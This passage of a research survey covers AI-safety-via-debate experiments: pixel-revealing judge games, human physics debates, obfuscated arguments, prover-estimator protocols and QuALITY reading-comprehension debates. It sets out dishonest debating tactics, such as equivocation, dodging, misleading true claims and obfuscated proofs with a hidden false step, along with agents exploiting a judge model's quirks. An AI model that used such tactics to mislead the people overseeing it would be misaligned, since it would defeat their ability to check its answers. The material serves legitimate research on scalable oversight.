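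Some of this comes from the format, because the opponent picks half of a very small set of cells to lower the judge's score, which leaves the judge with fewer useful ones. The experimenters suggest a version in which the proposer reveals three cells and the opponent one. They also found that a stronger opponent usually makes the proposer's claim more trustworthy but the judge's own reading of the cells less accurate, which is a good reason to report both measures.

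### Judges that learn from the games

Irving and colleagues had ruled out training the judge, and the experimenters agree that real oversight could not work this way. They trained judges anyway because the theory assumes a judge limited only by computation. If debate wins only because the frozen judge has blind spots, the theory does not explain why it wins.

In each training iteration, the agents search for their best play against the current judge. The judge then takes one learning step towards the true class based on the resulting cells, and the next game uses the updated judge. Exact search would be too slow, so every protocol gets 1,296 judge evaluations per image. Consultancy scores 1,296 random masks, two-turn debate scores 36 pairs of cells against 36 replies each, and four-turn debate considers six cells at each of its four turns.

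Some judges saw only the revealed cells, like the judge in 2018. Others also saw which class the agent had named, and the opponent's class if there was one. These are the results on MNIST:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, claim hidden | Selection accuracy, claim hidden | Judge accuracy, claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Two-turn debate, asymmetric | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
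| Two-turn debate, symmetric | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Two-turn debate, last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Four-turn debate, asymmetric | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| Four-turn debate, symmetric | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Four-turn debate, last | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

A consultant always names the class that the judge ranks first on the cells it reveals, so its two accuracies are equal. Consultancy matched or beat every form of debate on MNIST. Elsewhere, debate had slightly higher accuracy in only a couple of cases. On whitened FashionMNIST with the claim shown, symmetric two-turn debate reached a selection accuracy of 76.2%, against 75.5% for consultancy. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, where both protocols used a smaller search, two-turn debate led by 46.0% to 44.9%, a difference the experimenters judge not statistically significant.

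Training the judge also makes a stronger consultant raise accuracy instead of lowering it. In another run on whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reached 76.6% when the consultant searched 1,296 masks and 73.6% when it searched 324. A judge of the same design, trained on random masks, scored 64.6% when its predictions were averaged over all the masks. Well-chosen evidence can beat this ensemble by about 12 points on these images, but the judge has to be trained on evidence selected this way.

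Two-turn debate beat four-turn debate in almost every setting with trained judges, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. The limited search may be part of the reason, since a four-turn debater considers only six of the available cells at a time and the search covers less than 0.1% of all orderings. With the frozen judge, where play is exact, the two versions never differ by more than about 0.3 points in selection accuracy.

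Judges that saw the claim mostly learned to accept it, and their accuracy equals the agent's selection accuracy to within noise in every condition. The agent still has some reason to be honest, because training penalises the judge for accepting a false claim when the visible cells could have exposed it. The judge therefore gives such claims lower scores, and the agent makes a different claim. A judge that accepted everything would give every claim the same score and remove this incentive. False claims that four cells cannot expose still get through, and further training does not remove them.

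To test whether debate judges use the adversarial structure, the experimenters shuffled the cells so that the judge no longer knew who had revealed each one. With the claim hidden and the asymmetric rule, this lowered the judge's accuracy by 5 points in two-turn debate and 11.5 in four-turn debate. With the claim shown, it made almost no difference. This suggests that knowing who revealed a cell helped mainly by letting the judge work out which digit the proposer was defending. However, the judges that saw the claim had a different network design from those that didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

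In another design, the judge learned to say whether the proposer's claim was correct instead of classifying the image. This failed. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, for ten of the thirteen judges, and the best of the rest reached 20.4%. Meanwhile, the judges' training error kept falling. A likely reason is that a judge can be perfectly right about claims that are nearly always false, and the training target doesn't reward it for drawing out true ones. The experimenters conclude that a judge should learn to produce the answer itself rather than a verdict on someone else's.

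### When both sides name the same answer

The strangest results in the table came from symmetric debate. In the two-turn game with the claim hidden, the proposer nearly always named the right digit, but the judge was slightly less accurate than with random cells.

Suppose the proposer names 7, and that with best play on both sides the judge would give 7 a score of 0.7 and the strongest rival, 1, a score of 0.2. An opponent that names 1 loses by 0.5. If it also names 7, the payoff is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so agreeing is its best move. But then the payoff is zero whichever cells are revealed, so neither debater has a reason to prefer one cell to another, and the judge gets an effectively random mask. The proposer's answer stays accurate because if it named a wrong digit, the opponent could win by naming one that scores higher.

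This could not happen in the 2018 experiment, where the researchers assigned the two sides different digits, but it could under Irving and colleagues' general debate rules, which let both debaters give the same answer. The experimenters still recommend allowing agreement, because for open-ended questions there is no reliable way to tell whether two answers really differ. Their remedy is the last rule, which makes the opponent wait until all the cells are visible. The opponent can then bring the payoff to zero only when the proposer's class actually ranks first, so the proposer has to reveal cells that support it. With the claim hidden, this rule raised judge accuracy in the two-turn game from 58.4% to 87.8%. Showing the judge the claim only hides the problem, since the judge then reads the answer directly and hardly needs the cells.

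### What the opponent contributed

The experimenters think debate in this game mainly limits how much a strong agent can exploit a weak judge. They find no sign of the mechanism in the complexity argument, where an opponent's replies let the judge settle questions that no single piece of evidence could. In the two-turn game, that mechanism would need pairs of cells that keep convincing the judge of the true class whatever two cells the opponent adds. If such pairs helped the judge in a way that a consultant's four cells could not, a trained judge should have done clearly better with debate than with consultancy, and it did not.

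They also tested whether the judge could use some of the agents' computation if the agents could communicate with it. With each cell, the agents could send one bit with no meaning fixed in advance. Judges with this channel did about as well as judges without it on both whitened FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Between 70 and 87% of the information in the proposer's bits repeated the class it had named, which the judge already knew.

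The evidence supports this reading for small image classifiers, but there are reasons not to extend it further. The judges are networks with only two convolutional layers, and a larger judge might use an opponent's cells in ways these cannot. Four cells also leave little room for anything like an exchange of arguments. Most importantly, random evidence in these images already favours the correct answer, which is why averaging over it works so well. The experimenters note that random lines from a book would rarely help answer a specific question about it, and that averaging over them could even favour the wrong answer. In such a task, the ensemble might do barely better than guessing, and an opponent would have more to add.

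Consultancy was also a hard baseline to beat once the judge had trained. If a consultant can get nearly its best score by naming the true class, an opponent has little deception to expose. The experimenters advise checking this before running any comparison. They also suggest that hiding information may be the wrong way to limit the judge when testing arguments. A judge with unlimited computation could work out every argument that the visible cells support, so arguments help only a judge that lacks the computation to do so. On this view, debate should help most when the judge has the information but cannot process it.

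### The 2018 gain in this light

Debate again raised the judge's accuracy above what it reached with random evidence. On ordinary MNIST, the image set used in 2018, full-strength debate took the frozen judge from 60.6% to 88.8% in two turns and 89.9% in four, with the judge choosing among all ten digits. But consultancy took it to 90.4%, so an agent that sees the whole digit and picks the clearest cells can produce the entire gain without an opponent. On the other five sets of images, the judge did better after full-strength debate than after full-strength consultancy, by up to about 14 points.

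If the 88.9% that Irving and colleagues reported is read as a rough selection accuracy, the ensemble may be a fairer baseline for it. An agent that only predicted the judge's average verdict over many random sets of pixels might also have come close to 88.9%. This is a guess, because nobody reported an ensemble accuracy for the 2018 classifier, but the rerun's MNIST judge had almost the same starting accuracy and its ensemble reached 93.5%.

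These results do not show that the honest side's advantage in 2018 was an illusion. With assigned roles, the honest win rate measures whether the truth can survive a lie chosen to defeat it. The rerun instead measured which answer an agent picks when its only goal is to win. In frozen-judge debate, agents picked the true digit on about 95% of MNIST images, which fits with an advantage for honesty. The rerun did not test consultancy with assigned answers. Debate would probably beat that baseline easily, because a consultant told to argue for a wrong digit would need only one misleading mask out of 58,905. The 2018 debaters searched hard against a judge that could not adapt, and in the rerun, having an opponent made the most difference in that setting.

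## Human debate trials from 2018 to 2020

From 2018 to 2020, researchers at OpenAI used people as both debaters and judges to study whether a person can decide between two experts who argue in words and attack each other's claims. The pixel games cannot test this because they contain no arguments.

### The cat-or-dog game

The human trials began with a website where two people debate whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, shows a cat or a dog. Irving and colleagues suggest assigning the sides at random, because both debaters might tell the truth if they chose their own. The debaters write to the judge in plain language and can draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game.

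In their example, Alice honestly argues that an image shows a cat, and Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob has to explain the missing green, and his explanation will imply something about the nearby colours, which Alice can also question. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

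Each player can reveal only one pixel, but the threat of revealing it deters lies about colour. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is brown. If it is another colour, Bob can reveal it, prove that she lied and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take that as an admission that she is right. Bob faces the same threat, so the dishonest player has to lie about what the colours mean instead. The judge's inference fails if the opponent cannot see the photograph, does not care about winning or has already used the pixel.

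Irving and colleagues played the game only informally. They found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew the game, and the honest side usually won. They did not report the number of games or a win rate, and they left formal experiments to later work.

### The case for studying people first

In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell made a general case for experiments with human debaters in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay in the online journal Distill. Programs could not yet hold a real debate in natural language, but people could take their place in the meantime. This would turn part of the problem into social science, because researchers could test, without any machine learning, whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest.

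Irving and Askell expected that whether debate works would depend heavily on the judge. Debate might help a judge who can follow an argument and drop a mistaken belief reach conclusions they could not reach alone, but a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice would reward debaters for appealing to it. Debate might improve judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. Irving and Askell did not know which side of the threshold most people fall on, and they called the threshold itself only an intuition. They hoped researchers could find or train unusually good judges, much as psychologists had found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals.

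In a useful debate task, the experimenters know the right answer but the judge doesn't, and a wrong answer sounds plausible. The judge must be able to check a few facts, but a full proof must be too long for one debater to write out. The cat-or-dog game meets these conditions, but a judge can ruin it by asking each player to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player then wins because people struggle to invent details that quickly, a weakness an AI system may not share. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running the game at full scale without help from experienced experimenters.

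Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts at OpenAI on theoretical computer science. In one, the judge who was present throughout picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question at the start, which the honest debater did not notice or correct. In the next debate, the judge could comment and ask questions. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard type of logic problem, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest side. They present the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

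Their main worry was that human trials would make debate formats look safer than they were. People may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike it, so a format could do well in a trial but fail against a better liar.

### Physics puzzles and the failure of free debate

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes a longer effort at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics debated problems from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who did not. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that amount. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations, but settled on physics because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar concepts. The judge and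 debaters read the same problem, so the debaters' advantage was that they understood it better, whereas in the pixel games they only had more information.

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines, their answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The second baseline resembles what later researchers called consultancy. But many workers rushed. When the team switched to careful, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters, the debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

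Dishonest debaters could avoid being caught in several ways. In a debate about ice, the honest side asked whether an answer would still hold if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest side understood the question but pretended not to, asked for a definition and added a question of its own. The judge then had to remember which questions were still open. A dishonest debater could also set up the problem in a misleading way and make only true claims within that framework. The honest side spent its turns attacking these claims and never built its own case. Debaters often repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words instead of closing in on a flaw.

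The team gave up on statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They then changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked.

The new format replaced free text with rounds. Both sides simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other side concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrow disagreement. The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater loses if there is evidence that they lied, and any claim that both sides accept counts as true. The format makes it harder to change the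 subject and gives both sides the same chance to build a case and to attack.

### Cross-examination

Another problem was that a short phrase could mean different things in different rounds. One dishonest argument claimed that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater rarely had enough characters to explain the switch.

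Cross-examination forces a debater to choose one meaning for an ambiguous statement. In the ideal version, the experimenters save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the debate since then, and show its answers to the judge. If the copy gives one meaning, an honest opponent attacks the claim that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

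Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous word. The debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Pressed further, it claims five primes up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. When asked what "between" means, the dishonest debater answers "more than 5 and at most 10", and the honest debater can then directly challenge the claim that this range contains two primes.

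In the complexity analogy, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proofs may be far too long for the judge to read. Human debates need a substitute for this rule because people can't be copied. One option is to replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprises the opponent. Another is to question a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement. The 2019 team had not tested the teammate version when it reported.

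Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the tactics they had met by December 2020 and the rules they had added in response:

| Dishonest tactic | Added rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Structured rounds that follow one disagreement |
| Making true claims that together mislead | An extra question in each round about which answer the claims support |
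| Changing the meaning of a word | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question without end | A small payment, out of the debater's score, for choosing what to debate next |
| Overstating a probability | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

The payment works because the honest debater knows where the lie is. It can pay several times to steer the debate towards the lie and recover those payments by exposing it. A liar who attacks a sound argument also has to pay, but finds no error to expose. The scoring rule discourages overconfidence, which a reward for winning alone would encourage. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than one who puts it at 98%, 98% of the time.

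The team also screened judges, accepting only people who answered all five questions on a short critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This kept out careless readers and people who already knew the subject.

Neither report gives the number of debates, the honest side's win rate or the judges' accuracy, and neither shows that any version of the rules met the 90% target. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. When the reports describe a rule as solving a problem, that is the judgement of the people who designed the rule and often took part in the debates. The descriptions of dishonest tactics are more convincing, because one debate is enough to show that a tactic exists.

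### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

One tactic still worked under all the new rules. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one jet would reach further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

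Barnes and Christiano call such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so at least one of the claims must be false. But reliably telling which one would let the debater find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

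A dishonest debater can use the same trick to defend any false statement F. It takes a statement A that neither side can settle and that is true with probability 1/2, and makes two claims: A is true, and A implies F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but which one depends on A. To defend them, the dishonest debater brings in two more unsettled statements, B and C, and splits each claim in two:

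| Step in the argument | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. Every further split doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false, so after ten splits in total there are 1,024 steps. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow will reach the false step on average once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge sees a correct step.

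The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest debater facing a sound proof of 1,024 steps can say that it contains a mistake somewhere that is too hard to find. Judges who believe any argument that survives attack will accept the obfuscated argument, while judges who doubt every argument that could contain an undiscovered flaw will reject the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments small enough for a search to find one flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws do not matter, which is far less than they had hoped. The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They argue that limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the reach of debate from NEXP to MA, the class of problems where a single prover writes out a proof of manageable length and a judge with access to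 random numbers checks it.

Barnes's team believed that dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every physics problem the team had studied, and published examples for an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team's honest arguments looked similar to the dishonest ones. One had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide correctly. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce them. When a reader asked whether other physicists had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

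A game with a few pixels that debaters cannot fake could not have exposed obfuscation, which requires a debater who knows that a conclusion is wrong but not why. The digit game has no chain of reasoning to hide a false step in. The cat-or-dog game has reasoning, but every dispute ends at a pixel that both players can see, so the honest player always knows which claim about the picture is false. An experiment that simulates greater ability by giving debaters all the information leaves out cases where a debater cannot find the error.

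### A theoretical reply

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) later addressed the debaters' limits with protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. In the basic version, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that this works only if the debater can write out every step in a form that people can judge. An AI system may reach its answer through learned shortcuts, and a version that people can judge may be impossibly long. Breaking such an answer into smaller questions and debating one of them brings back the obfuscation problem.

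*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks a claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, now gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to name the false one, and the prover can object that an estimate is too high or too low. In the example with 1,024 steps, an estimator who cannot find the flaw can put each step at about 99.9%. If the prover cannot find it either, it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong. The paper's proof relies on this kind of computational indistinguishability, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell the cases apart. With 1,024 steps at 99.9% each, one could easily be false, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion.

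*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. The protocol's guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which is roughly that arguments should not depend on arbitrarily small changes in estimated probabilities. A long honest proof can easily violate this assumption. If all 1,024 steps of a proof are true but the estimator gives each a 99.9% probability, and errors are independent, the estimated probability that the whole proof holds is about 36%. An argument with several independent lines of support does much better because it survives doubt about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, dishonesty still gives no advantage, but the honest side may be unable to establish a true answer.

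Commenting under the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In her view, a judge could always have stopped the liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, suggested that most people who knew of the problem had also feared that liars could win, and that the result should reassure them about this. Both readings fit the theorem, which covers stable arguments but leaves open how many of the arguments that people need from AI systems are stable.

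### How reliable a debate should be

The same exchange also covered what standard a trial should meet. In 2019, Irving and Askell had argued that relative accuracy may be enough, because a finding that one debate format beats another might carry over to future systems better than a finding that a format works 90% of the time. Barnes and colleagues chose the 90% target because the theory predicts a systematic advantage for honesty, which a small gain over a baseline would not show. In 2025, Barnes again argued for a very high standard, with well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply. She objected that researchers looking for a statistically significant margin need many debates, which pushes them towards cheap and shallow ones. Irving agreed that the high standard had set her trials apart from some later work. He also thought that experiments since 2018 had been too weak in various ways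 to detect obfuscated arguments.

Detecting a rise in judge accuracy from 50% to 60% with the usual statistical thresholds takes nearly 400 debates in each condition. A format that really works should stand out after 20 debates, because a judge guessing between two answers would get at least 18 of them right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Confirming that accuracy is above 90% takes more debates, since even 28 correct verdicts in a row would not quite rule out a true rate of 90% at the 5% level.

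Even when debate scores highly, researchers need to know how well judges do unaided. The OpenAI team's physics quiz partly served this purpose, but the team published no scores, so nobody can compare its formats with later ones. Michael and colleagues, whose New York University debates also used human debaters, did report judge accuracy alongside a one-sided baseline. Researchers can measure the unaided judge and also check whether debate gets nearly every answer right. But both measures can mislead if the dishonest debaters are weak, because a format that scores 95% against debaters who have never practised obfuscation could still fail against one who has.

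## Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Researchers adapted the pixel game to language using reading comprehension. A story replaces the image, and debaters who have read it show short word-for-word quotations to a judge who has not. Like a pixel, each quotation is a small, genuine piece of the whole, and a debater can still choose a misleading one. In most of these experiments, debaters can also tell the judge what a quotation means, which debaters in the pixel game could not do.

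### Sentences in place of pixels

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) is the closest copy of the pixel game. Its agents show the judge sentences from a short passage and make no arguments. The judge is a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about such passages, then frozen. Each possible answer has its own agent, which reads the whole passage and picks the sentence that most raises the judge's probability for that answer when the judge sees the sentence instead of the passage. If the agent may show more, it adds sentences one at a time in the same way.

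Some agents search by trying every sentence on the judge, while others learn to predict how the judge would react and never consult it during the game. To test whether the chosen sentences would also persuade people, Perez and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two collections of English exams, RACE (four options) and DREAM (three). Five people answered each question after reading a single sentence picked to support one of the options. The table shows the share of people who chose the agent's answer.

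| Who picked the sentence | RACE, agent's answer right | RACE, agent's answer wrong | DREAM, agent's answer right | DREAM, agent's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| People | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Search agent | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

The search agent here tested its sentences on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the learned agent predicted how BERT would respond. Every agent did better when defending the right answer, partly because on RACE, people already chose it twice as often as chance with no evidence. The learned agent's sentence raised the share of people choosing an answer by 22 percentage points when the answer was right and 15 when it was wrong. The latter increase nearly doubled the share who chose the wrong answer, so one genuine sentence can mislead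 people quite well.

On RACE, the learned agent also persuaded people more often than the search agent, although the search agent had direct access to the judge. Perez and colleagues suspect that search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge model for reasons no person would share, while an agent that only predicts the judge tends to miss such quirks. This is another small-scale case of judge hacking, but this time people could see that the evidence was poor.

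All the agents in the table worked alone, as consultants do. Perez and colleagues also let agents compete, each adding sentences to a shared pool after seeing what the others had shown. When people saw evidence for every option, they could answer accurately from about a fifth of the passage.

A useful test of debate needs questions with wrong answers that someone can defend. In early trials on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a passage, agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer, because the passage rarely contained a second plausible one.

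### The QuALITY questions

Most later experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of older books, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Freelance writers, many with backgrounds in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Other readers then answered the questions with no time limit, said whether each had one clear answer, and picked the most tempting wrong option, called the best distractor.

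A second group had the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or search for a word, and five more seconds to answer. If most of this group got a question wrong, Pang and colleagues put it in the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 questions. New readers with unlimited time answered 89.1% of the HARD questions and 93.5% of the whole collection correctly by majority vote. The best model of 2021 scored 46.7% on the HARD questions and 55.4% on the whole collection. By the end of 2023, a language model given the full story scored above 90% on a selection of the HARD questions.

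These questions suit debate partly because the stories are invented, so general knowledge rarely helps the judge. The answers are also hard to find by skimming, and readers rated 81% of HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. Writers meant the wrong answers to fool a hurried reader, so a dishonest debater has a plausible answer to defend.

### Two negative results in 2022

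*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first debates on these questions, which gave no evidence that debate helps. The researchers hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the correct answer or a strong distractor. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The collection has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

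The 194 judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, could read the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some judges got the story alone, some got the story with both sides' quotations, and some got the quotations and the arguments as well. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Accuracy depended a little on how the experimenters had chosen the wrong option:

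| Wrong option had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations helped by 4 to 10 points, but adding arguments reduced that gain by 2 to 5 points. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after being misled. Every ten extra words in an argument also raised the chance that a judge chose its answer by about 1.2 points.

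Parrish and colleagues thought that rebuttal might be what was missing, because the two writers had argued without seeing each other's work. They added it in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers rebutted the existing arguments and could add new quotations. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct option was that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong option replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The dishonest writer quoted the ship's worry about damaged passengers and argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted a line in which the ship says that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

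The 16 judges this time were the better half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement, with the story open, and they could decline to answer. They judged once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. A comparison group saw the story and all the same quotations without any arguments. These are the results after the second judgement:

| When declining pays | Judge sees, besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
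|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% confidence | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Below 60% confidence | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Below 75% confidence | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Below 75% confidence | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the stricter payment rule, both groups were right on 83% of the questions they chose to answer.

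Badly written arguments do not seem to be the reason. Members of the team read four stories and rated the arguments on a ten-point scale, and the averages ranged from 7.1 for dishonest rebuttals to 7.9 for honest ones. Between 85 and 90% of the rebuttals answered the argument they were attacking. The raters noticed two kinds of question. In the first, the wrong option is false, and its defender has to quote out of context or lie. In the second, such as a question about a story's mood, both options are defensible but one is better, so debate has little deception to expose.

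### Skilled debaters and a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues changed most of this design at once. Their judges saw only the quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, which the interface highlighted as genuine. The judges could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. Of the 19 people who took turns debating and judging, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debating team and six were on the research team.

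The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. The debaters write their openings at the same time, so that neither can build on the other, and afterwards take turns. A turn has at most 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotation, so a round reveals less than 2% of an average story. After each round the judge updates the probabilities and either continues or ends the debate. The judge's score is

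log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at once scores −1. A judge at 90% confidence gains from another round if it is likely to raise that confidence by two points, so the penalty is mild. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge ends up giving its answer, with no charge for length.

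Michael and colleagues ran the same game with human judges, but used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| Condition | Number of sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
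| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and they needed fewer rounds. The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and thought of consultancy only in June, by which time the group of participants had changed. When the team adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

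The study did not test unaided judges. But in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would probably have scored about 50%. The study estimated the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, based on the debaters' ratings of how often the official answer was correct. By these estimates, human debate closes 80% of the gap between an unaided judge and the ceiling, and human consultancy closes 56%.

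The experiments with GPT-4 gave no such result, and their 2-point difference in favour of consultancy could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges facing a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, presumably because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A weak model therefore makes consultancy look better than it is, since consultancy is only dangerous when the consultant can deceive.

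### Why the judges still made mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge was wrong and tagged each with one or more causes. Each human condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so each percentage below represents a handful of cases.

In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest side had left important evidence in the story unused. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could reply to the judge's latest reasoning. A further 13% involved a faulty question, which no debate format can repair. In consultancies, the main cause, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

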